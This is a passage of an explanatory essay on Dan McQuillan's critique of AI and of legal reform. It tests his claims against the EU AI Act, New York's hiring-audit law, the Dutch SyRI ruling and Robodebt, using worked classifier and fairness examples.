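# Dan McQuillan on AI regulation and the limits of legal and policy reform

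## Who is Dan McQuillan, and what does he think AI does?

Dan McQuillan is a critic of artificial intelligence (AI) who teaches at Goldsmiths, University of London, and wrote *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Most proposals for limiting the harms of AI call for laws, regulators and audits that check a system against set criteria such as accuracy or bias. McQuillan doubts that these measures can work. He would rather the workers and communities affected by AI organise their own councils, and he wants society to depend less on large-scale computing, a strategy he calls decomputing. His doubts about regulation come from his view of how AI works and what institutions do with it.

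### Career and writings

McQuillan has a degree from Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, and is now Senior Lecturer in Critical AI, according to the announcement of his webinar *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026). He was previously Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing. Between his doctorate and these posts, he worked with people with learning disabilities and mental health issues, built websites with asylum seekers, led a citizen science project in Kosovo and held digital posts in the National Health Service and at Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, according to Goldsmiths' staff page *Dr Dan McQuillan*. He was Amnesty's Director of E-communications, according to The Conversation, a site on which academics write for the public. His examples repeatedly involve psychiatric patients, refugees and welfare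 claimants.

The writings cover a little over a decade. The title of "Algorithmic States of Exception", which Goldsmiths lists under 2015, is his term for automated exclusion that has the force of law without being law. In a 2018 article, he explained machine learning to social scientists and proposed people's councils to contest its results. He still hoped for a different kind of AI in the talk *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019). *Resisting AI* followed in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT introduced the general public to large language models, the systems that generate text. He gave written evidence on those models to a House of Lords committee in September 2023. By 2026 his interest had moved to what AI reveals about politics and the economy. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (April 2026) and *Beyond AI* (September 2026) treat AI mainly as a symptom of a wider breakdown.

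### How a classifier draws its line

McQuillan bases his account of AI on one piece of mathematics, which he explained in 2018 with the example of a tumour. Suppose doctors have scans of many growths and know the size and density of each, and whether it turned out to be malignant. If they plot size against density, the malignant cases form one cloud of points and the benign cases another, and the clouds overlap at the edges. The task is to find the line that best separates the two, called the decision boundary, so that doctors can classify a new growth by which side it falls on.

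In the simplest version the algorithm gives each growth a score:

score = *a* × size + *b* × density + *c*

A positive score means "malignant" and a negative one "benign", so the boundary runs wherever the score is zero. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values of *a*, *b* and *c* and measures the total error in its predictions against the known diagnoses, which is called the cost. It then adjusts the three values slightly to reduce the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the clouds overlap, some growths always fall on the wrong side of the line. Benign growths on the malignant side are false positives, and malignant growths on the benign side are false negatives. Shifting the line towards the benign cloud catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

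In this example, a person chose size and density as the features to use. A neural network, the method behind most current AI, builds its own features from raw input such as the pixels of a scan. It consists of layers of connected nodes, and training passes the error back through the layers to correct the weight of each connection. The resulting boundary may bend through thousands of dimensions, but the procedure still works by reducing error. It works equally well on house prices and on people whom the police suspect of terrorism.

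### When the points are people

A decision boundary reflects which features tend to occur together, but not why. McQuillan cites image classifiers that confidently labelled a school bus lying on its side as a snow plough. This limitation matters more when the data describe people, because the data also reflect the habits of the institution that collected them. Arrest records depend on where police looked for crime as well as where it took place. Police who follow a model trained on those records return to the same streets, and the new arrests go into the next round of training data. McQuillan's *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, describes a similar loop in which an algorithm labels a family "troubled" and the label then affects the family's dealings with social services.

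Correlation can still be useful. The tumour classifier also works by correlation, and a doctor can act on a reliable correlation without knowing the cause. The objection is strongest where a prediction changes how an institution treats someone, and that treatment helps make the prediction true.

McQuillan's complaint about opacity covers a technical problem and an institutional one, and he often does not distinguish between them. McQuillan acknowledges that engineers can read every weight in a neural network, but the weights do not translate into reasons that a person could dispute. Institutions also keep their criteria secret. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), which he adapted from the book, describes NarxCare, an American platform that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Vets write prescriptions for sick dogs in the owner's name, and NarxCare counted those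 drugs as the owner's own. Hospitals and doctors then refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. The fault lay in the records and in the secrecy around the score, so a perfectly legible model with the same records would have done the same harm.

The feature of AI that matters most to McQuillan's politics is that it sorts people. He told Computer Weekly's *AI interview* in June 2023 that AI determines who gets something and who is a risk, whatever the field. He links this to austerity, calling AI a way "to divide an ever smaller pie". After the 2008 financial crash, British public services had more people to help and less money, so software that classifies claimants as deserving or undeserving suited them.

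In 2018 McQuillan used a well-known American dispute to show that better arithmetic does not settle how people should be classified. The company Northpointe made software that scores defendants awaiting trial on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe called the scores fair because a 7 meant the same for everybody, with 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who received that score going on to reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked instead at defendants who did not reoffend. The software had rated 42% of the Black defendants in that group as medium or high risk, compared with 22% of the white defendants.

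Both sets of figures can be correct at once, as a made-up example shows. Police will rearrest 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B. In each group, the software flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
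| Will not be rearrested | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 40% | 10% |

The flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. Tuning can't remove this conflict as long as rearrest rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The rates may also reflect heavier policing of one group. McQuillan concludes that people have to debate the choice as a question of values. This is probably his best technical point, and it doesn't depend on AI performing badly.

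It does fit classifiers better than chatbots. A language model produces text, and sorts nobody until an institution uses it for that purpose.

### Apparatus, thoughtlessness and "anti-fascist"

McQuillan rarely uses "AI" to mean only the software. He calls AI an apparatus, which *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* defines as a configuration of concepts, investments, policies, institutions and subjectivities (roughly, how people understand themselves) that together produce a certain kind of result. On this view, a welfare risk score comes as much from the budget cut, the supplier contract and the official belief that claimants cheat as from the trained model, so correcting the model's bias leaves those other causes in place.

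If the whole apparatus counts as AI, then every harm a welfare office does with a computer counts as a harm of AI, and it becomes difficult to tell what the software added. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients and that McQuillan often cites, relied on a crude averaging of annual income and used no machine learning. He could reply that this is why he looks at the apparatus, but then the case is evidence about automated administration in general, and much less about neural networks.

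"Thoughtlessness" comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who used it to describe Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. McQuillan uses it to mean an inability to criticise instructions, a lack of reflection on consequences, and a belief that a correct ordering is being carried out. He argues that AI produces this condition in the organisations that use it, because officials can't question a score if they can't see the reasons for it. He also rejects the usual remedy, a "human in the loop" who reviews the machine's output, because that person answers to an institution with its own interests. Evidence could confirm or refute this claim about how officials behave under pressure.

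McQuillan's book has "anti-fascist" in its subtitle, but he told Computer Weekly, "I'm not saying AI is fascist", adding that the technology lends itself to solutions of that kind. He compares classifiers to right-wing populism, which blames social problems on the innate character of some group and proposes to exclude that group. A classifier similarly assigns a person a risk based on correlated traits, without accounting for social causes. He also notes that IBM's German subsidiary supplied the Nazis with punch-card machines, and that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the mathematics of correlation, were eugenicists. He uses "anti-fascist" to describe arrangements that people build in advance to protect social relations against a turn toward fascism, because he thinks waiting to oppose fascism until it arrives is too late.

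The historical part is a weak argument about present uses. Epidemiologists use the same mathematics to show who dies of poverty, and McQuillan relies on such work when he cites an estimated 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity in Britain. The point about usefulness is stronger, because a government that wants to exclude people at scale needs a cheap way to pick them out, and classifiers provide one.

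### "Fake knowledge" and the results of 2026

McQuillan also makes the much stronger claim that AI produces "fake text and fake knowledge, even when it seems to get it right". He argues that a language model generates text by its statistical similarity to the training data, without common sense or any grasp of causes. He writes in *Public policymaking* that a model is working exactly as designed when it invents a fact, and that any meaning its output seems to have comes from the reader. He extends this argument to AI's predictions and image classifications, and describes AI's inferences as a rehash of the status quo that cannot yield genuine insight.

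Results from 2026 count against this. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The answer was not in the training data, because nobody had it. Whether the model understands its own proof is a question for philosophers of mind, but the proof is new knowledge for anyone who checks it.

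His forecasts have fared little better. In his 2023 submission to the Lords, *Response to call for evidence*, McQuillan thought it "quite possible" that the language-model bubble would burst within three years, and he expected models to degrade as they consumed their own output. He was certain that the result would not be artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's that can solve complex problems in unfamiliar circumstances. By the time the three years ended in September 2026, the models had become far more capable. That spring, McQuillan himself had taken continuing "massive financial and strategic investment" as his starting point. He may still be right about general intelligence, depending on how broad a range of abilities it requires, but an open problem in geometry is surely a complex problem in unfamiliar circumstances.

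McQuillan has not softened his wording. The webinar announcement describes AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims", and *Beyond AI* calls it "unable to deliver on its promises". This is arguable if it refers to the promises of politicians who expect AI to rescue hospitals and schools, but it is wrong as a description of what the systems can do.

### What his case on regulation needs

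Some of McQuillan's case against relying on regulation depends on this claim and fails with it. He told the Lords that the dangers of rogue AI were "fake" and that warnings about them were a form of hype, which would make regulation aimed at such dangers a distraction. That dismissal assumes AI systems are weak, so it gets harder to defend as they grow stronger. His prediction that attempts to run public services with language models would fail because of the models' limits has the same problem. Because AI can produce things of value, rules for using it well can have a purpose. Regulators therefore have benefits to weigh, and McQuillan has to show that the harms outweigh them.

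Most of the rest of his argument requires only an institution that sorts people and does not have to explain itself. The NarxCare patients would have been no better off even if the same platform could prove theorems. His worries about a few companies controlling the necessary computing power, and about data centres taking electricity that others need, do not depend on the claim either. In *Public policymaking* he reports that the Greater London Authority had to halt applications for new housing in West London because data centres were using up the grid's capacity. He said in 2019 that outrage at false positives misses the underlying problem, which is that somebody has imposed a single idea of what is best and ranked people by it.

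His argument about "epistemic injustice" falls in between. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term for the wrong of believing someone less than they deserve, and McQuillan applies it to officials who believe the computer over the claimant. If the computer is usually right, believing it is less obviously unjust. But the disproof of Erdős's conjecture was credible because nine mathematicians could check it line by line. A claimant with a high fraud score has nothing comparable to check, and better models may make officials less willing to hear her side.

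## Why does he think law and regulation cannot check AI's harms?

A claimant who cannot see how a computer scored her might turn to the law for rules against discrimination, an audit of the system, or a right to have a person review her case. McQuillan makes five arguments against relying on such measures across a talk, a book, an interview and several essays. They support two different conclusions. The weaker is that regulation is not enough, because it reduces some harms without addressing their causes. The stronger is that regulation is futile and people who campaign for it are wasting their time. McQuillan sometimes writes as if he holds one view and sometimes the other, but most of his arguments support only the weaker one.

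### Fairness law on an uneven field

In his 2019 talk, McQuillan said that an alternative to harmful AI needs "more than ideas of fairness expressed as law". He argued that such laws treat society as an even playing field and so hide the inequalities behind "perfectly legal injustices". *Non-Fascist AI* (McQuillan, 2019) makes clear that he means discrimination law. There he dismisses codes of AI ethics as public relations, but takes more seriously the proposal to treat AI's unfair results like any other discrimination. Discrimination law, however, works largely by comparison. A court asks whether an employer or an office treated someone worse than others because of a characteristic such as race or sex. There is usually no case if everybody gets the same bad treatment, or if the reason is poverty, which is not among the characteristics listed in British equality law.

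In one of his examples from 2022, British hospitals charge some patients 150% of the cost of their treatment because their immigration status bars them from public funds, and those who do not pay face the threat of deportation. Suppose a hospital bought software to identify patients to charge, and an auditor found it equally accurate for every ethnic group. The software would pass a common test of fairness, but more people would get bills they could not pay.

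However, the government that imposed this charge could also abolish it. Laws also set benefit rates and minimum wages, so an argument against anti-discrimination law is not an argument against all law. Nor does equality law always assume that people start from equal positions. McQuillan himself reports that British guidelines in the first wave of Covid-19 classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators, and that the government's policies breached its duties to disabled people under the Equality Act. The law failed to prevent this injustice, but better enforcement might have.

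### Audits, debiasing and human review

McQuillan also said in 2019 that removing bias from datasets "leaves the core of AI untouched". An invented example helps show what he means. A welfare office has 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
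| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 15% of the people flagged have done anything wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces thousands of false accusations.

An audit could help considerably. The auditor might find that 9,900 of the honest claimants were born abroad, and that the software flags 14% of them but only 4% of the rest. Lowering the higher rate to 4% would spare 990 of them from being wrongly flagged. Better records might reduce the errors for everyone, although the rate of false flags would have to fall to about 0.9% before a flagged person was as likely to be guilty as innocent. The auditor could also recommend that a flag lead only to a phone call, and that the office keep paying benefits until it has evidence of fraud. These changes would matter more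 to most of the 4,950 than any likely gain in accuracy.

McQuillan would still object to the purpose, even if a perfect classifier flagged the 1,000 fraudulent claimants and nobody else. The office could have used the same records to find claimants who aren't getting money it owes them, but it chose to look for fraud. He borrows the philosopher Henri Bergson's idea of a "ready-made problem", one that an institution hands over with its own assumptions built in. In *Non-Fascist AI* he writes that "how can we predict who will do X?" is the wrong question, because the damage done by poverty, racism and neglect is already well known.

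Some people who work on AI ethics share this frustration. According to Reboot's *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, McKane spent two and a half years at the Partnership on AI, which promotes "Responsible AI", and often wanted a theory of harm that did more than encourage "playing whack-a-mole" with separate ethical issues.

The usual safeguard is a person who checks each flag before the office acts. McQuillan replies that the "self-interested institution-in-the-loop" will absorb this person. A careful reviewer in the invented office would clear about 85% of the flags, and a manager with a savings target might conclude that the reviewer is too soft. McQuillan reports that many American states make doctors and pharmacists use databases like NarxCare, the opioid-risk platform, under threat of professional sanction, and that the system also analyses the doctors' own prescribing. A doctor who thinks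 a score is wrong therefore has to consider her own career.

McQuillan's argument leaves out what the welfare office would do without the software. To find the same 900 cases by random checks, it would have to investigate about 90,000 people, 89,100 of them honest. Caseworkers could follow their hunches instead, but prejudice in hunches is harder to audit than bias in software. Anyone who thinks a welfare office should look for fraud therefore has some reason to want both the software and the audit. Legislators can also decide which purposes AI may be used for, as the EU did when it banned certain uses in its AI Act.

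### Exclusion without an appeal

In a state of exception, a government suspends legal protections, traditionally in the name of an emergency. Martial law is a familiar example. In the 1920s, the German theorist Carl Schmitt, later a member of the Nazi Party, argued that the sovereign's role was to suspend the law for the public good. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben uses the term "bare life" for people in such conditions, whom the state has stripped of any political or civil existence. McQuillan's examples are the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay and the Moria refugee camp in Greece.

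McQuillan borrows Agamben's distinction between law and the *force* of law. In McQuillan's telling, Agamben holds that the fascist states of the 1930s kept their constitutions and built a second structure beside them. McQuillan argues that risk scores can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Someone who crosses a statistical threshold can lose a benefit or a prescription and may never learn why, which leaves her nothing to appeal against. He describes this as a "continuous partial modulation of life chances" and does not claim that it amounts to an emergency.

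McQuillan's model is the American no-fly list, which keeps people off planes without an explanation. According to a leaked official guide, "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary" for a listing. He expects correlations found by machine learning to become the grounds for suspicion. NarxCare, which predicts addiction risk, is closer to what he fears. He writes that past sexual abuse has served as a predictor, so a patient could lose her painkillers because somebody had assaulted her. He also cites Airbnb, whose software scores guests on the people they know and on supposed traits such as "conscientiousness" and "psychopathy". The company has banned guests with excellent reviews for unexplained "security reasons".

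These cases all involve secrecy, but a refused holiday booking is far less serious than detention at Guantanamo. In *Healthily futile*, Selkälä (2022) objected to the book's "nightmarish visions of Big Brother" and warned against basing a critique on a caricature of AI. The Orwell Society's reviewer found the book's cases "firmly rooted in the here and now". The cases are real, but McQuillan's "virtual camp" is a forecast he derives from them.

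The law is also more involved in these cases than his theory suggests. American states imposed the duty to consult opioid databases, so they can change its terms. Travellers challenged the no-fly list in *Latif v. Holder*, and in 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the government's procedure for contesting a listing was unconstitutional. The government then began to tell American citizens whether they were on the list. The case had taken four years, and McQuillan could fairly answer that such a slow remedy is little use to a patient who needs painkillers now.

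### The state as promoter and referee

Regulation needs a government willing to enforce it, and McQuillan thinks governments have too much invested in AI. Austerity gave them one motive, since classifiers offered a cheap way to ration services. In 2017, while Brexit dominated British politics, the government published a strategy to transform its "inner workings" through automation. McQuillan argues that presenting such changes as technical allowed ministers to tighten the conditions for benefits without democratic debate.

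Economic growth is the other motive. According to Critch and Luke's *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised a twentyfold increase in computing capacity, a National Data Library and "AI Growth Zones". The zones give data centre developers access to land and power. McQuillan's *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the government had also designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, which lets ministers override local planning objections, and had suggested loosening copyright rules after Google asked for this. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted to deal with the largest companies through "statecraft", which McQuillan takes to mean diplomacy in place of taxes and rules.

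McQuillan does not see Europe as a way out. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he calls the EU as committed to AI as Britain is, and cites its plan to become an "AI Continent". Many European governments now want "sovereign AI", which they would control themselves so that an American president could not switch it off. McQuillan argues that it would serve the same centralised institutions, and that a far-right government could take these over, as he believes the cost-cutting office DOGE did in the United States. He also notes that the far-right bloc in the EU supports digital sovereignty. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* claims more bluntly that the liberal push for digital sovereignty "plays into the hands of emerging technofascism".

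This argument is too hasty, because a policy does not become far-right when far-right parties vote for it, and a hospital that depends on foreign software has good reason to care who can turn that software off. Governments also promote most of the industries they regulate. For example, they subsidise airports but still ground unsafe aircraft. They do have a conflict of interest over AI, but that is usually a reason to make the regulator independent of ministers.

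McQuillan thinks the problem lies in the kind of government we have. He told Computer Weekly that he is "so dismissive" of calls for good government because he sees a continuity between present governments and the more fascistic ones he expects. He pointed out that the Nazis drew on America's segregation laws and on the camps of European colonial powers, and that they came to power through elections.

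Standard definitions of fascism count against a simple continuity between liberalism and fascism. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* quotes Roger Griffin, the scholar from whom McQuillan takes his own definition, who lists anti-liberalism among fascism's features, and Jason Stanley, who calls fascist nationalism a repudiation of the liberal democratic ideal. Police files and civil servants can pass from a liberal government to a fascist one, but the new rulers also have to remove obstacles. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, describes leaders in authoritarian systems as weakening legal checks and balances, which they would have little reason to do if the checks had no effect.

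A 2026 book by Matthias Pfeffer, Jürgen Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz blames today's concentrations of wealth and power on three decades of under-regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*. That is consistent with McQuillan's diagnosis, since a state captured by industry would also regulate too little. McQuillan and the three writers disagree over whether citizens can regain control of such a state.

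Several reviewers think McQuillan has not shown what AI in particular has to do with fascism. Stürmer and Carrigan, writing for the London School of Economics in 2023, called the link "tenuous" and said that he rarely goes beyond older anti-fascist critiques of bureaucracy. They found one original idea in the book, that AI worsens the social contradictions which fascism will then claim to solve, but considered it "incompletely developed". Nathan Schneider's review *Resisting AI* similarly concludes that the enemy is structures of power "that have been there all along" rather than a new technology. George credits the book with a "robust technical understanding", whereas Stürmer and Carrigan see a disconnect between the technical parts and the politics. These judgments can both be right, because McQuillan explains clearly how a classifier sorts people, but fascism also requires a movement and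 a public that tolerates it, and a classifier creates neither.

Others have since made the comparison, including Coeckelbergh (2026), whose *Technofascism* finds "striking resemblances" between historical fascism and the forms of control that have come with digital technologies. Even a close resemblance would not show whether regulation could interrupt the process.

### What "AI governance" takes for granted

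McQuillan's last complaint is that regulators take the use of AI as given. In 2022 he called AI governance a "timid idea" that "accepts a priori what we're already being subjected to". A governance board at the invented welfare office would discuss error rates and appeals, but somebody else would already have decided that claimants need scoring.

That is a fair description of a board that can only advise, but not of a regulator that can ban a system or a local council that refuses planning permission for a data centre. Both can question whether the system or data centre should exist.

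He makes a related charge against AI safety, by which he means policy aimed at threats to human existence. He writes in *Public policymaking* that the previous British government downgraded ethics in favour of this "nebulous concept", so officials overlooked everyday problems of access to social security, healthcare and education. He says in *Labour's AI Action Plan* that Labour continued the policy. He blames the creation of Britain's AI Safety Institute on the influence of effective altruism and longtermism, which he presents as putting vast numbers of possible future people ahead of those alive now.

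The government later gave him some support when it renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But other regulators cover discrimination and data protection. Safety policy has displaced their work only if they lost money, staff or political attention to it, and McQuillan's essay contains no figures on this. Some measures also serve both causes. Requiring developers to record failures and let outsiders inspect their systems would help a wrongly accused claimant as well as a researcher worried about bioweapons.

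### Not enough, or futile?

In 2019 McQuillan demanded "more than" law, which still leaves a role for law. *Public policymaking* supports the weak reading more directly, because he asks for "public policymaking that supports decomputing". He would have no reason to ask for this if he thought policy could do nothing.

McQuillan wrote in 2022 that "none of the liberal mechanisms of regulation and reform will support" the struggle to replace present-day AI with technology built on solidarity. Someone can agree with that and still expect a regulator to stop NarxCare from counting a dog's prescriptions against its owner.

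Other passages do support the strong reading. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* McQuillan urges opponents of data centres to form democratic assemblies rather than "fruitlessly appealing to existing authorities to follow the rules", because he thinks the big companies have captured the regulators. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* he writes that no political party "is going to defend us". Computer Weekly reported his view more cautiously, saying he believes state regulation has only a slim chance of reining in the worst abuses. He also credits a grassroots campaign and a public inquiry, which is an instrument of the state, with halting Australia's Robodebt scheme.

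Regulation would be futile only if industry controlled the state so completely that public pressure never produced a useful rule or ruling. None of the five arguments shows this. The argument about growth comes closest, but it only gives reasons to expect weak laws and reluctant enforcement, which campaigners can sometimes overcome.

McQuillan still writes about law. His chapter with Daniela Gandorfer and Matilda Arvidsson, *New Digital Technologies, Law, and a Non-Fascist Life*, appeared in July 2026 in the volume *Global Governance by Data*. According to a description published by the Social Science Research Council, the volume attempts to "critique and renew" legal and technological infrastructures, though McQuillan does not necessarily share the aim of renewal.

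A sympathetic reviewer makes the best case against the strong reading. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, accepts that AI often exposes "the comprehensive failure of the law to address real injustice", but objects to the book's dismissal of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The review points to noyb, an activist organisation that brings lawsuits under the regulation, and argues that Meta had kept its new platform Threads out of the EU largely because it feared such suits. Meta launched Threads there in December 2023, so the law may have delayed the launch by only five months. Still, noyb's members are organising collectively, as McQuillan wants people to do, when they go to court.

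## Do the EU AI Act, audits and the courts bear him out?

McQuillan expects governments to write weak laws on AI and enforce them reluctantly. There is now enough evidence to test this prediction. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and courts in several countries have ruled on what states do with people's data. The results might support the weak reading of McQuillan, that regulation is not enough, or the strong one, that it is futile.

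McQuillan says little about the AI Act. In his recent essays he attacks the EU's enthusiasm for AI but mostly does not discuss the Act's provisions, so any verdict on the Act has to apply his general arguments to it.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting that an individual will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software that predicts where crime will happen.

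Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or help decide who gets welfare benefits. The supplier must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, and design the system so that a person can overrule it. The organisation that uses the system must assign trained staff to oversee it. A public body must also write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use, setting out which groups the system could harm and what the body will do if that happens.

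For most of these uses, the supplier itself checks whether it has met the requirements. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors. If a product does not profile people, its supplier may also decide that it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The supplier must document that decision and register the system.

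The Act does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and migration authorities must follow most of the high-risk rules, but they register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply at borders. Refugees and suspects, who often appear in McQuillan's examples, therefore get less protection than job applicants.

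Software that scores welfare claimants for fraud would probably count as high-risk under the Act. Its supplier would have to measure its error rates, and the welfare office's reviewers would need training and the authority to clear people it flags. But the office would not have to justify looking for fraud. This supports the weak reading. The Act's bans count against the strong one, because they rule out some purposes however accurate the software is.

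Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Act's design in 2021, when it was still a draft. They objected that the EU was protecting fundamental rights with the rules it uses for toys and lifts, under which manufacturers largely certify themselves. The EU could have followed its rules for medicines, which a public authority must license before sale. They also objected that private standards bodies with "no fundamental rights experience" would settle much of what the law meant in practice, and that people harmed by an AI system had no way to complain.

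The final Act lets people complain to a regulator and entitles them to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Legislators also added the impact assessment. Campaigners had pressed for such changes, so criticizing the draft was worthwhile.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, defends treating AI as a product. She argues that because people make software, they should have to document how they built it and answer for the harm it does, as other manufacturers do. The documentation addresses part of McQuillan's complaint about opacity, because a judge can read who chose the data and what the tests found.

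### The postponed duties

Companies do not yet have to keep most of those records, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems less than a month before they were due to apply.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 |
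| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and welfare | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Even the rules already in force are new. The Commission announced that on 2 August 2026 it would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and that enforcement of the bans would also begin, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

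The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. A standard turns a vague duty, such as sufficient accuracy, into something a company can test, and the law presumes that a company that follows the standard complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had worried about what these private bodies would write into the law, but the first problem was their lateness.

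The Act also has a grace period, under which a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design hadn't changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. Chatbot suppliers change their products constantly, so they will soon lose this protection. It will help most with older classifiers that score people and rarely change, which are the kind McQuillan worries about.

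The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. They now only have to "take measures to support" that understanding. Yet the same law also tightened the Act by adding the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and criticises the Omnibus for doing too little about it. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time.

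Given McQuillan's argument about growth, one would expect the delay, since the EU defended it partly by citing the cost to business. The delay supports the weak reading. The strong reading is untested here, because nobody can know what the high-risk duties will achieve until companies have to obey them.

### New York's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, which makes it a better test of audits. It requires employers who use certain hiring software to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with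 a ratio of 0.4 could publish it and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such software at all. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies can therefore use the same program, and only one of them may need an audit. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether anyone has broken the law.

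Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may treat groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. Hiding them risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

The city relies on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same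 companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

This strongly supports the weak reading. But the failures come from particular choices, and another city could require every employer to register its software, set a minimum ratio and send inspectors. McQuillan could answer that the weak drafting was no accident, since the city delayed the law twice and held two rounds of public comment before settling on rules that leave so much to employers. That explains how such laws end up weak, but it does not show that a stronger one would fail.

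### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

A Dutch court ended a system very like the ones McQuillan describes. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined government records on matters such as work, tax, benefits and housing to flag people for fraud investigations. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups sued in 2018, and a large trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the government kept the risk model secret and nobody could check how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

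SyRI is the clearest evidence against the strong reading. The groups defeated the whole system, whereas an ordinary appeal would have corrected only one person's score. But the remedy came about six years after the government gave SyRI its legal basis, and the judges accepted that looking for welfare fraud was a legitimate aim. A more open system might have survived. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private companies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". McQuillan's objection to the purpose of such systems went unanswered, as one would expect if the weak reading is right.

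### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months while out of work. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand money back and leave her to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

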